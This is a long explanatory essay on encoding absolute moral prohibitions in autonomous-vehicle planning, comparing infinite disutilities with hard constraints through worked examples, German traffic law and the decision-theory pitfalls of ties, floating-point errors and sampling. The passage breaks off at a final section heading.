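# Infinite utilities and constraints as ways to encode absolute moral prohibitions in autonomous vehicles

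## What an absolute prohibition means for a car that optimises

An absolute moral prohibition forbids an act or outcome whatever good would come of breaking it. "Never endanger a child" is one if meant literally. An autonomous vehicle's planning software, however, optimises by scoring each available movement and choosing the one with the best score. The score is a sum, so a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another, as when saving a few seconds makes up for passing a few centimetres closer to the kerb. An absolute prohibition rules out such trade-offs. A programmer can encode it by giving the forbidden outcome infinite negative utility, or by adding a constraint that removes the forbidden movements before scoring starts.

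The choice between infinite utilities and constraints relates to an old division in moral philosophy between judging acts by their results and judging them by rules.

### Results and rules

The first of these is consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that moral properties depend only on consequences. In its best-known form, act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done. On this view, a promise matters only because of what would happen if somebody broke it. Nobody knows the results of an act in advance, so a usable version works with expected utility. Each possible outcome of an action gets a number for how good it is (its utility), and the expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

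Deontology holds that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts it with consequentialism using a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. If the killing has no other relevant effects, consequentialism requires it and deontology forbids it. Deontologists usually forbid killing even when it would prevent several other people from committing killings of their own. Absolutists keep the rule whatever the consequences, so only their version is an absolute prohibition. Kant, for example, endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. Threshold deontologists keep the rule until the consequences become bad enough. They would not torture an innocent person to save two lives but might to save a thousand, and they struggle to explain why the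 threshold is a thousand and not nine hundred.

### How a car plans a movement

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains to readers outside engineering that every optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variables are whatever the decision-maker can set, which for a car means steering, throttle and brake. The objective is the number to maximise or minimise. Control engineers usually minimise it and call it a cost function, which is utility with the sign reversed. The constraints determine which decisions are allowed.

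A car typically plans at two levels. At the upper level, it chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) simulate a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder, and it takes the option with the lowest cost.

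At the lower level the car needs a trajectory, a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A common method is model predictive control (MPC). The controller reads the car's current position and speed, uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different steering and braking commands would lead, and searches for the sequence of commands that minimises its objective function over that short horizon. It then carries out only the first step, discards the rest, takes new measurements and plans again, many times a second. This replanning lets the car correct its errors and account for a pedestrian who has just come into view.

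Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers at Stanford University, give a cost function with two terms for a car that should follow a path and steer smoothly:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The planner evaluates the trajectory at N points in time. The distance between the car and the desired path at point i is e(i), and the first sum runs over all N points. The steering angle at point j is δ(j), and the second sum adds up the N − 1 changes in angle from one point to the next. The programmer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂.

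To illustrate the weights with invented numbers, suppose a car is half a metre off its line and its error is measured at four points. If it holds the wheel still, its error is 0.5 m at every point, so the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. If it steers back, its errors might be 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 m, which reduces the first sum to 0.29 but adds 4 degrees of steering change. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.1, the total is 1 for holding still and 0.69 for steering back, so the car steers back. If C₂ is doubled, the total for steering back rises to 1.09, and the car stays half a metre off its line. The weights give neither aim priority over the other and only set the rate at which the car trades one against the other.

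A constraint has a different form. Let d(i) be the gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian at point i, and require

d(i) ≥ 1 metre, for every i from 1 to N.

This is a hard constraint, an inequality that every acceptable solution must satisfy, whatever the value of the cost function. A trajectory that passes a pedestrian at 0.9 m is therefore excluded rather than penalised, however well it holds the line. Inequalities of the same form express the car's physical limits, such as the maximum angle of its front wheels. But the car is physically unable to exceed that angle, whereas only the inequality somebody wrote prevents it from passing a pedestrian at 0.9 m. Laufer and colleagues call constraints like the one on passing distance values-driven constraints. They count putting a value in the wrong place, as a constraint when it belonged in the objective or the reverse, among the ways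 an optimisation can go wrong.

### Why not just a very high price?

Gerdes and Thornton propose that cost functions correspond to consequentialism and constraints to deontology. A controller that keeps recalculating the best commands for the present situation behaves much as act consequentialism prescribes. If collision avoidance is a constraint, the car will avoid a collision whenever some available combination of steering and braking makes that possible, however rough the ride.

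Gerdes and Thornton think that neither costs nor constraints suffice alone. A pure cost function would need far more information than a car has, since a laser scanner gives a poor idea of who is standing where and how badly a collision would hurt them. It can also reward the wrong things, as in an example they borrow from the transport researcher Noah Goodall. A car chooses to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet because he is more likely to survive, which gives motorcyclists a reason not to wear one. Using constraints for everything does no better. When Gerdes and Thornton made both lane boundaries hard constraints, the simulated car stopped behind an obstacle and stayed there, blocking the road for everyone behind. When crossing the boundaries was assigned a cost instead, the car could go round. They settle on treating collision avoidance as a constraint and mobility and, more debatably,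 traffic law as costs. Other fields also combine the two approaches. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a chapter first printed in 2014, cites the rules for radiation exposure, which combine optimisation with a dose limit for each individual.

An engineer might still ask why the collision needs a constraint, when it could stay in the same sum as everything else with a weight a million times that of a change of steering angle. Gerdes and Thornton give three answers, some better than others.

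When some costs are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the optimisation problem can become poorly conditioned, so that a tiny change in the data produces a large change in the answer. If moving a centimetre nearer to a pedestrian adds a million units of cost and a degree of steering adds one, a one-centimetre fluctuation in a sensor reading can make the car steer sharply. This is a serious problem for a controller that computes a trajectory, but hardly one for a planner that compares four listed options, since the planner only has to find the smallest of four numbers.

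They also point to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. The problem with the wager is that a large enough penalty dominates the decision, however improbable the penalty is. This objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to an infinite penalty as to a penalty of a million, so it is hardly a reason to prefer the infinite one.

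The remaining answer, that a finite penalty hides the priority, seems the best of the three. People believe that avoiding a pedestrian comes first, not that it is worth exactly a million steering corrections. A constraint puts that priority in the program, where others can read it and argue with it. A finite penalty puts the pedestrian first only as long as everything weighed against it stays small.

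Programmers still use a large finite number to encode a prohibition. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to choose between holding its course and swerving left or right when braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Their Kantian reward term, which is off by default, deducts 100 points only if the car swerves into a pedestrian. Holding course into a pedestrian incurs no deduction under this term, because it penalises the act of swerving into someone rather than the outcome of a pedestrian being hit. They chose 100 because it is large relative to any positive reward the car could earn. That reasoning is sound in their simulation, where the car is told exactly how many pedestrians are in each direction. But if a swerve had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone, the expected deduction would be only 0.01 points, which almost any small advantage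 would outweigh.

The match between costs and consequentialism is also looser than Gerdes and Thornton suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism describes a version with a lexicographic ranking, in which violations of rights are compared first and all other harms serve only to break ties. This theory never allows anyone to violate a right for the sake of happiness, but because only consequences count, it would allow one violation to prevent two. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), argue that standard decision theory can accommodate some plausible versions of non-consequentialist ethics but has more difficulty with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the difficult cases for expected utility.

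### The two encodings

The infinite-utility encoding assigns a utility of minus infinity to every forbidden outcome, and the car still maximises expected utility. The constraint encoding uses inequalities to remove every forbidden action, and the car optimises over the rest.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, combine constraints and infinite utilities in one formula. They assign each action sequence that satisfies the rules its ordinary total of welfare, and every other sequence minus infinity. If at least one sequence satisfies the rules, the result is the same whether the planner searches only the permitted sequences or searches all of them using these values. They add that the permitted set shrinks as the planner considers more people and looks further ahead, and that it may be empty.

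The formula assigns minus infinity to actions that break a rule, so it can be applied only when those actions can be identified in advance. On a street, there is usually only some probability that an action will lead to the forbidden outcome, and the two encodings can then give different results. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) addresses such choices and keeps a separate list of forbidden states, because a large enough positive utility can outweigh any finite negative one. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses constraints for agents that learn by trial and error. It looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms.

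### A child behind a parked van

We can compare the encodings using one example. A car has to cover 100 metres past a row of parked vans, and a child may be standing behind one of them. The car can pass at 50, 30 or 15 km/h, or it can wait until the pavement is clear. The distance takes 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h, 12 seconds at 30 km/h and 24 seconds at 15 km/h, which gives the delays below.

The probabilities are invented and far higher than real ones. At 1 in 10,000, a car that drove down such a street ten times a day would strike a child about once every three years. The situation is realistic enough, though. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) develops speed control for a car that can only estimate how likely a pedestrian is to cross, and reports tests of it on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

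Suppose first that the programmer uses neither encoding and sets the penalty for a strike equal to 1,000,000 seconds of delay, or about eleven and a half days. An option's expected loss is its delay plus the probability of a strike times this penalty.

| Option | Delay | Probability of a strike | Expected cost at 1,000,000 s per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 s | 1 in 10,000 | 100 s |
| 30 km/h | 4.8 s | 1 in 100,000 | 14.8 s |
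| 15 km/h | 16.8 s | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.8 s |
| Wait until the pavement is clear | 60 s | 0 | 60 s |

Even with a penalty of a million, which sounds prohibitive, the car chooses to drive past the vans at 30 km/h, an ordinary residential speed. It accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a child to save 12 seconds over the next slower option.

The car's choice changes at three values of the penalty for a strike, measured in seconds of delay. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 4.8 seconds and lowers the probability of a strike by 9 in 100,000, so it is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 4.8 ÷ 0.00009, or about 53,000 seconds. Slowing again to 15 km/h adds 12 more seconds and lowers the probability by another 9 in a million, which is worthwhile above about 1.33 million seconds. Waiting adds a further 43.2 seconds and removes the last 1 in a million, which is worthwhile above 43.2 million seconds,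 or 500 days.

A defender of finite values can fairly reply that a million seconds was too low a value for a child's life. If the life is instead valued at 75 years, or about 2.4 billion seconds, the car waits, as an absolutist would want. But it waits only because the delay is a short 60 seconds. If the pavement stayed busy for more than about 40 minutes, the delay would outweigh the risk of passing at 15 km/h, and the car would go. A finite value therefore works like a threshold deontologist's rule, with the threshold determined by the value chosen. To guarantee that the car always waits, a programmer would have to know in advance the longest delay and the smallest probability of harm that it will ever meet.

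## Deciding which rules are absolute and writing them so a car can check them

Most rules of the road should not be absolute. Before a programmer can encode an absolute rule, by infinite utility or by constraint, somebody has to decide which rules qualify and what would count as breaking them.

### Rules a car may break at a price

A car can get stuck if its programmer makes too many rules absolute. In Gerdes and Thornton's blocked-lane simulations, a car with hard constraints on both lane boundaries stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. It did the same when the constraints were replaced with a very high cost for crossing the lines.

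Once they softened the boundaries, the outcome depended on the penalty for crossing each line. In a passing zone the penalty for crossing the left line was low, and the car went round through the oncoming lane. The ban on hitting other vehicles stayed hard, so the car could do this only when nothing was coming. Where a driver cannot see far enough to pass safely, they suggest keeping the left line's penalty high and letting the car use the shoulder, perhaps only after it has stopped and found no other way to move. A soft line is tolerable because a painted line matters mainly for what may be on the other side, which the hard collision rule protects directly.

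Gerdes and Thornton would treat traffic law in general this way because of how people drive. Drivers exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour, cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle, and routinely roll through four-way stops. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at these intersections because they waited for everyone else to stop. People seem to weigh the law against their time and the chance of a ticket, much as a cost function would. A car that applied every rule rigidly would slow the traffic around it, and the public might reject it.

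This argument is better support for a claim about what people will tolerate than for one about what a car ought to do. Gerdes and Thornton themselves find a robot that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling". A driver who speeds makes one decision on one road, but a manufacturer that sets a weight makes the same decision for every car it sells and has a commercial reason to favour quick journeys.

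An expert group that advised the European Commission took a narrower view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group treats traffic rules as a means to safety, so a car may sometimes break one for safety or to protect another basic interest, as when it mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through, but not for comfort or efficiency. By that standard, the simulated car may not cross a forbidden line just to keep moving, though it might if standing still on a fast road put people in danger. Where a rule and safety conflict, regulators could change the rule or have the car hand the decision to a human who has enough time and information to make it. They could also let the car break the rule, provided that it can explain why and that the courts can judge the explanation afterwards.

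*Ethics of automated vehicles*, a paper on breaking traffic rules for road safety, develops this recommendation for two cases, speeding and mounting the pavement. It rejects a separate traffic code for automated cars and proposes that governments, with input from citizens, define the goal functions that the cars optimise. Governments rather than manufacturers would then set the most important weights, but traffic rules would still be weighted rather than absolute.

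German law relies on a human instead. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended up to May 2026, governs cars that drive themselves within an approved area. If such a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, sends the data needed to judge it, and waits for permission. In the blocked lane, this car would stop as the simulated one did, but it would stay there only if the supervisor refused or the radio link failed.

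The supervisor can lift the ban on breaking traffic law, but if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stop safely. The Act accepts an approval under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 in place of a German permit, but the car must meet the technical requirements of section 1e either way.

Germany's rules for drivers in general, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), make a similar division in their opening section. The ban on harming or endangering anyone is unqualified, but drivers may hinder or annoy others as far as the circumstances make unavoidable. The first rule is something like a constraint, while the second treats inconvenience as something to minimize.

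Giving a finite penalty to breaking a rule that should be absolute is as much a mistake as making a lane line absolute. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) describe a simulated self-driving agent that compares plans by the penalty points they incur. In their opening illustration, failing to stop for people who are crossing incurs 3 points and rolling over a stop sign incurs 2. An agent that minimised its total would fail to stop for people at one crossing rather than roll over two stop signs. They offer the three-point scale only as an illustration and later refine the pedestrian penalty, but enough stop-sign violations would outweigh any finite penalty.

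Designers can sort the rules by looking for exceptions that people would accept. Few would object if a car crossed a line on an empty road to get past a fallen tree, so crossing the line can carry a finite penalty. Hardly anyone would let a car hit a pedestrian, however much time it saved the passengers, so the collision rule should be a constraint.

It also matters whether the car can always obey. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission set up in 2016 by Germany's transport ministry (BMVI), observes that a modern constitutional state uses absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases, such as the ban on torturing people in custody. An official can always obey that ban by doing nothing, but a car travelling at 50 km/h has to act to avoid a collision, and occasionally no action will avoid one. An absolute rule against collisions therefore needs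 to specify what the car does when every action breaks the rule. Each hard rule a programmer adds makes such conflicts more frequent, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

### Replacing harm with collision

"Never endanger a child" belongs on the short list, but a car could not check it as written. Gerdes and Thornton found the same problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. To obey this law, a car would need a concept of harm and a way to predict which movements cause it. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival before choosing whom to save. Gerdes and Thornton think this ability would be much harder to build than the self-driving car itself.

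They replace harm with collision and propose three ranked rules:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or rule 2.

A car can predict a collision from positions and speeds without estimating anyone's injuries. It only has to sort what it detects into pedestrians and cyclists, vehicles, and everything else, which Gerdes and Thornton considered feasible with the sensors of 2016. The new wording also drops Asimov's clause about inaction, so the car must not initiate a collision but does not have to block one that someone else initiates.

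The simpler rules sometimes give a worse result. A car that follows them will cause heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton accept this because collisions should be rare and because people may prefer a car whose priorities they can understand. The BMVI commission accepted a similar trade-off when it put people before property. It recognised that property damage can include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, but it kept the rule because it is technically feasible and should reduce accidents in most cases.

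Other gaps are more serious if the original aim was "never endanger a child". A car that passes ten centimetres from a child at 50 km/h clearly endangers the child but breaks none of the three rules. A swerve that avoids one collision can also leave two other cars unable to avoid each other. Gerdes and Thornton mention this in a footnote and suggest that communication between vehicles and a suitable choice of constraints could prevent it.

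The rules also classify by type of object, so only rule 2 protects a child in the back of another car. The BMVI commission describes a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can avoid driving towards them only by going over a cliff. Read literally, the three rules require the car to go over the cliff, because rule 1 protects the children and no rule mentions people inside the automated car. The commission holds that nobody may oblige a person to die for others, but also that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. These principles conflict on the hillside, and the commission concludes that nobody can program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question.

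### Writing the inequality

The German traffic rules go some way towards closing the gap left by near misses. A driver who overtakes a pedestrian or cyclist must leave at least 1.5 m in built-up areas and 2 m elsewhere. For a child walking along the edge of a town street, that is already an inequality a car can check:

d(i) ≥ 1.5 metres, for every point i at which the car is overtaking,

where d(i) is again the gap between car and pedestrian.

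A child who might be behind a parked van is harder, because there is nobody to measure the distance to. The traffic rules also require drivers to go no faster than lets them stop within the stretch of road they can see. If v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and s the visible distance, this means

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ s.

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 m to stop from 50 km/h, 8.5 m from 30 km/h and 3.2 m from 15 km/h. With 60 m of clear road ahead, a car at 50 km/h passes this test easily, but a child could run out from between two vans 10 m in front of it.

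To cover that child, the programmer has to say where a child might appear and how fast the child might move. Let the vans stand g metres to the side of the car's path, and let a child run out at u metres per second. The child takes g/u seconds to reach the path. A car that holds its speed covers v·g/u metres in that time, so its front has already passed any child who started closer than that. For any child who starts farther ahead, the car has to be able to stop. It can do one or the other in every case if its stopping distance is no longer than v·g/u:

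v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·g/u.

Dividing by v gives a speed limit for a moving car:

v ≤ 2a·(g/u − t).

With the same reaction time and braking as before, the limit comes out as follows.

| Gap between vans and car's path | Child at 2 m/s (hurrying) | Child at 3 m/s (running) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | must not pass | must not pass |
| 1.5 m | 14 km/h | must not pass |
| 2 m | 29 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 43 km/h | 19 km/h |

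The child's assumed speed matters as much as the width of the street. At a gap of 2 m, assuming the child is running rather than hurrying cuts the permitted speed from 29 to 10 km/h. Both versions of the rule are faithful readings of "never endanger a child", and both are absolute in that no saving of time justifies an exception.

The law helps somewhat with the assumption. Austrian road traffic law, as published on JUSLINE, lets road users trust one another to follow the rules but makes an exception for children, whom drivers must protect by slowing down and being ready to brake. A car may therefore assume that an adult on the pavement will wait, but not that a child will. The provision does not specify what running speed to assume for the child. If the programmer allows for every physically possible case of a child running out, the car cannot pass a row of vans on a narrow street. The alternatives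 are to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely or to accept a small probability of harm.

The inequality also implies that only the car's own actions count, because it covers only a child struck by the front of the car. A child could still run into the side. That may not violate a rule against initiating collisions, but it does violate a rule against any harm the car could have prevented. To follow the second rule, the car would have to wait until nobody could be behind the vans.

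The check must also cover at least the time the car needs to stop, which is about 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h with the figures above. If the planner checks for collisions only one second ahead, it can approve a movement that hits nobody in that second but makes a collision certain in the following one.

The last thing to define is a measure of how badly the car breaks the rule. The car uses it only when every available movement breaks the rule, to find the least bad one. A yes-or-no test would treat passing a cyclist at 1.4 m as the same violation as passing at 10 cm. The shortfall below the required 1.5 m distinguishes them, since it is 10 cm in the first case and 1.4 m in the second. For a collision, speed at impact is a reasonable measure, because the car can predict it much better than it can predict an injury.

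### The word "child"

Gerdes and Thornton allow that a car may not always classify objects correctly, and an absolute rule is only as reliable as the label that triggers it. Suppose the software mistakes one child in twenty for an adult. A rule that protects only recognised children gives those children no absolute protection. A rule that protects every pedestrian and cyclist still covers them, and fails only when the software does not recognise a person at all. It is therefore safer to apply the prohibition to people in general and use the label "child" only to add caution, so that a mislabelled child loses only some of the extra margin.

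German law gives another reason to keep age out of the absolute rule. The BMVI commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act makes the first prohibition law by requiring that an accident-avoidance system not weight lives by personal features when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), who propose a method for weighing road users' competing claims in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, read the commission's rule as leaving room only for broad types such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The three ranked collision rules use only such types, so they seem to be allowed.

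This ban applies only once harm to somebody has become unavoidable, so a car that slows down for children but not for adults does not break it. In ordinary driving, German traffic rules require drivers to exclude any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, above all by reducing speed and being ready to brake. Section 1e requires an automated car to comply with the rules addressed to drivers, so it has the same duty. Under the commission's fifth rule, cars should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

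Bonnefon and colleagues reach a similar position through fairness. They suggest that researchers use collision statistics to find which groups of road users suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road. Manufacturers could then make their cars take more care around those groups, and policymakers might require this. They also suggest that cars might slow down and leave more space around people whose behaviour is hard to predict, such as young children. There must be evidence that the car can detect the group reliably, that the group's harm is high for its time on the road, and that protecting it does not raise the total harm to any other group above its present level. The first condition is hard to meet for children, since a car has to judge age from size and movement.

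The difficult case is caution that moves risk from one person to another. If a car shifts half a metre away from a child and towards a cyclist in the next lane, it puts the cyclist in more danger because of the child's age, even though no accident is expected. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow such a shift as long as total harm to cyclists does not rise above its present level. The BMVI commission applied a stricter test to programming that minimises the number of victims, which it thought could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Slowing down comes much closer to passing that test than moving over does, because it lowers the danger to nearly everyone nearby. A programmer who wants to add caution around children should therefore reduce the car's speed before shifting its position.

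In Germany, a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone must treat a child and an adult alike when choosing between two people. Before that point, it may use its estimate of a person's age to slow down and leave a wider margin. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that regulators may let a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash follow from how it distributes risk in ordinary driving. If its margins depend on age, the car would then also distinguish by age in the crash, where the Road Traffic Act forbids it.

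## Assigning infinite utility when the options can be listed

Once somebody has worded the prohibition so that a car can check it, a programmer has to build it into the car's choice of manoeuvre. This is easiest at the upper level of planning, where the car can evaluate every manoeuvre on its list. There the programmer can set the utility of the forbidden outcome to minus infinity and leave the rest of the expected utility calculation unchanged.

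### The procedure

Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, explains the standard calculation to moral philosophers and argues that its utilities need not worry deontologists. A utility only measures how strongly reasons favour an outcome, and those reasons can include duties. With an absolute prohibition, the calculation has five steps:

1. List the available options.
2. List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
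3. Give each permitted outcome a finite utility and each forbidden outcome a utility of −∞.
4. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, and add up the results for each option.
5. Take the option with the largest total.

In symbols, the total for an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O),

where P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O if the car takes option A, u(O) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Two rules of arithmetic do the rest. Minus infinity times any positive number is minus infinity, and minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity.

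Suppose the car on the street of parked vans can predict exactly what will happen. A child will step out in a few seconds, and the car will hit the child if it drives at 50 or 30 km/h, but not if it drives at 15 km/h or waits. If hitting the child has a utility of −∞ and each second of delay lowers utility by one, then driving at 50 or 30 km/h has a utility of −∞, driving at 15 km/h has −16.8, and waiting has −60. The car therefore drives past at 15 km/h. It would make the same choice if the programmer deleted the two fastest options and had it compare the other two by delay.

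Many planners already generate a set of candidate trajectories, discard those that collide with the predicted position of another road user, and score the rest. The code may give a discarded candidate an infinite penalty, but this only marks it as unusable and is never multiplied by a probability. The method works because the planner treats its predictions as certain. If a prediction is wrong, the chosen trajectory can still hit someone.

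A programmer can similarly encode a requirement by giving the required outcome a utility of plus infinity. If one option is certain to produce that outcome and the others cannot, the car takes that option.

### Why the number has to be infinite

When the outcomes are certain, whether a large finite disutility can replace an infinite one depends on how many small harms can be weighed against it. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that taking an innocent life is worse than causing any number of mild headaches. In his terms, one requirement has lexical priority over another if a single violation of it is worse than any number of violations of the other. If every headache adds the same disutility, enough headaches will exceed any finite disutility assigned to a death, so this view requires assigning the death an infinite one.

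The same holds for delays. If a child's life is valued at 2.4 billion seconds, 40 million one-minute delays weigh as much as the child. No single car will face that choice, but a manufacturer might. A million cars that each make ten trips a day, with a one-minute delay on every trip, would accumulate 40 million delays in four days. Valuing the life ten times as highly would only extend this to 40 days.

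One way to keep the utilities finite is to count each additional small harm for less than the one before. In Smith's illustration, one headache has a utility of −1, two headaches −1½, three −1¾, and so on. The total approaches −2 but never reaches it, so a death with a utility of −2 is worse than any number of headaches. The drawback is that equal harms to different people no longer count equally. If the harms are one-minute delays, the eleventh passenger's delay counts for about a thousandth of the first passenger's, only because ten other people are also delayed.

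The bounded scale limits the risk of death that delays can justify, an advantage Smith does not discuss. Suppose the programmer keeps the total penalty for delays below 2 and sets the penalty for a death at 2 million. Saving one passenger a minute would then justify an extra risk of death of at most 1 in 2 million, and no amount of delay could justify an extra risk of 1 in a million. An ordinary finite penalty sets no such limit. But below the limit, the car still trades seconds against a child's life, which an absolute prohibition forbids.

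### When every option carries some risk

The real car does not know whether there is a child behind the vans. Passing at 50 km/h carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike, so its expected utility is

0.0001 × (−∞) + 0.9999 × 0 = −∞.

Passing at 30 or 15 km/h also has an expected utility of −∞, because any positive probability of the prohibited outcome is enough. If waiting has no risk, its utility is −60 and the car waits. It would still wait if the pavement stayed busy for a week. An absolutist may be content with this, since the car does exactly what the prohibition requires.

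But waiting still carries a small risk. An impatient driver might pull out around the stationary car and hit the child, and that may count under the rule as an outcome of the decision to stop. We can assume the chance of this is 1 in 100 million.

| Option | Probability of a strike | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 in 10,000 | −∞ |
| 30 km/h | 1 in 100,000 | −∞ |
| 15 km/h | 1 in 1,000,000 | −∞ |
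| Wait | 1 in 100,000,000 | −∞ |

All four options now tie, even though driving past at 50 km/h is 10,000 times as likely to kill a child as waiting.

A programmer cannot escape the tie by treating waiting as perfectly safe. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, discusses regularity, a principle many philosophers accept, under which a rational person gives probability zero only to what is logically impossible. A strike after the car has stopped is very unlikely but logically possible. If regularity is right, the one case in which infinite disutility works under risk never arises.

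Some philosophers call the tie paralysis, because every option is worth −∞ and they take any action worth −∞ to be forbidden. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that this misdescribes expected utility theory, which permits any option with the highest value, however low that value is. Since the options are tied, all of them are permitted, which he calls the permissiveness problem.

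In software, either description can be correct, depending on how the programmer wrote step 5. Python's built-in function for finding the largest item returns the first one when several tie for largest. With the options in the order of the table, the car would drive past the vans at 50 km/h. Another common method is a loop that starts with a "best value so far" of −∞ and replaces it only when it finds something strictly better. No option here is strictly better than −∞, so the loop ends without choosing one. A programmer who tested only cases with one perfectly safe option would not notice either fault.

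Lee-Stronach's main example also concerns autonomous vehicles. A public official must decide whether to raise their speed limit slightly. Passengers would be happier, but pedestrians might misjudge the speed of the quiet cars, and she believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's death. One report predicts many more deaths if she raises the limit, while another predicts a few more even if she doesn't. If a death has infinite disutility, her two options are equally good, although the evidence plainly favours not raising the limit.

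In Smith's starker version, a doctor has three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease, and the chance of a fatal reaction is 1 in 5 for one, 1 in 100 for another and 1 in 100 million for the last. If a death has infinite disutility, the doctor may prescribe any of them. Smith also points out that nothing on the scale is lower than minus infinity, so two deaths are no worse than one. A car that could not avoid hitting someone would therefore rank hitting one person and hitting two as equally bad.

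### Coin tosses and opposed infinities

Assigning plus infinity works less well. Hájek criticizes the form of Pascal's wager that offers believers an infinite reward. Suppose a person tosses a coin and believes only if it lands heads. The expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinity, so tossing the coin is as good as deciding to believe. The same holds if belief depends on a die roll or a lottery ticket. Hájek adds that somebody who ignores the question and has a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so that has infinite expected utility too. If every action has the same expected utility, the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

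Suppose the programmer assigns plus infinity to getting an injured passenger to hospital. Driving there is then worth no more than tossing a coin to decide whether to go. In the example of the street of parked vans, the programmer might reward the child's safe passage with plus infinity instead of penalising a strike with minus infinity. Every option gives the child a good chance of being safe, so all four tie, even if waiting is perfectly safe. In that case, penalising a strike would at least make waiting the best option.

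One could break the tie by choosing the option with the best chance of the infinite reward, a response Hájek takes from the philosopher George Schlesinger. The car would then wait, because waiting has the lowest chance of a strike. Hájek objects that this adds a principle Pascal never used. An engineer need not mind adding one, but the tie-breaking rule then decides every choice among risky options, and the infinite utility has no effect on those choices.

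Expected utility is undefined when an option combines positive and negative infinities. If the car carrying the injured passenger has to pass the vans, its expected utility includes plus infinity for the hospital and minus infinity for the child. Unlike a tie, this leaves no value to compare with the other options.

Computer arithmetic works the same way. Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic (the way processors represent fractional numbers), infinity minus infinity and zero times infinity both give a value called "not a number". If waiting has no risk, a program that follows step 4 computes 0 × (−∞) + 1 × (−60) and gets "not a number" instead of −60. Testing whether that value is greater than another always returns false, so a loop that looks for the best option will skip the only safe one. The programmer can avoid this by removing outcomes with zero probability before multiplying.

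A less visible problem arises when a car estimates probabilities by simulation. The infinite penalty rules out any option in which a simulated strike occurs, so the number of simulations determines how much risk the car takes. Suppose the planner simulates 1,000 futures for each option. If the true risk of a strike at 50 km/h is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 futures contains one. The planner then records a probability of zero and gives the option a utility of 0, and the car drives past at 50 km/h. With 100,000 futures for each option, the planner would almost always reject 50 km/h, but more than a third of the time it would find no strike at 30 km/h and choose that speed.

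### The axiom that infinite utility breaks

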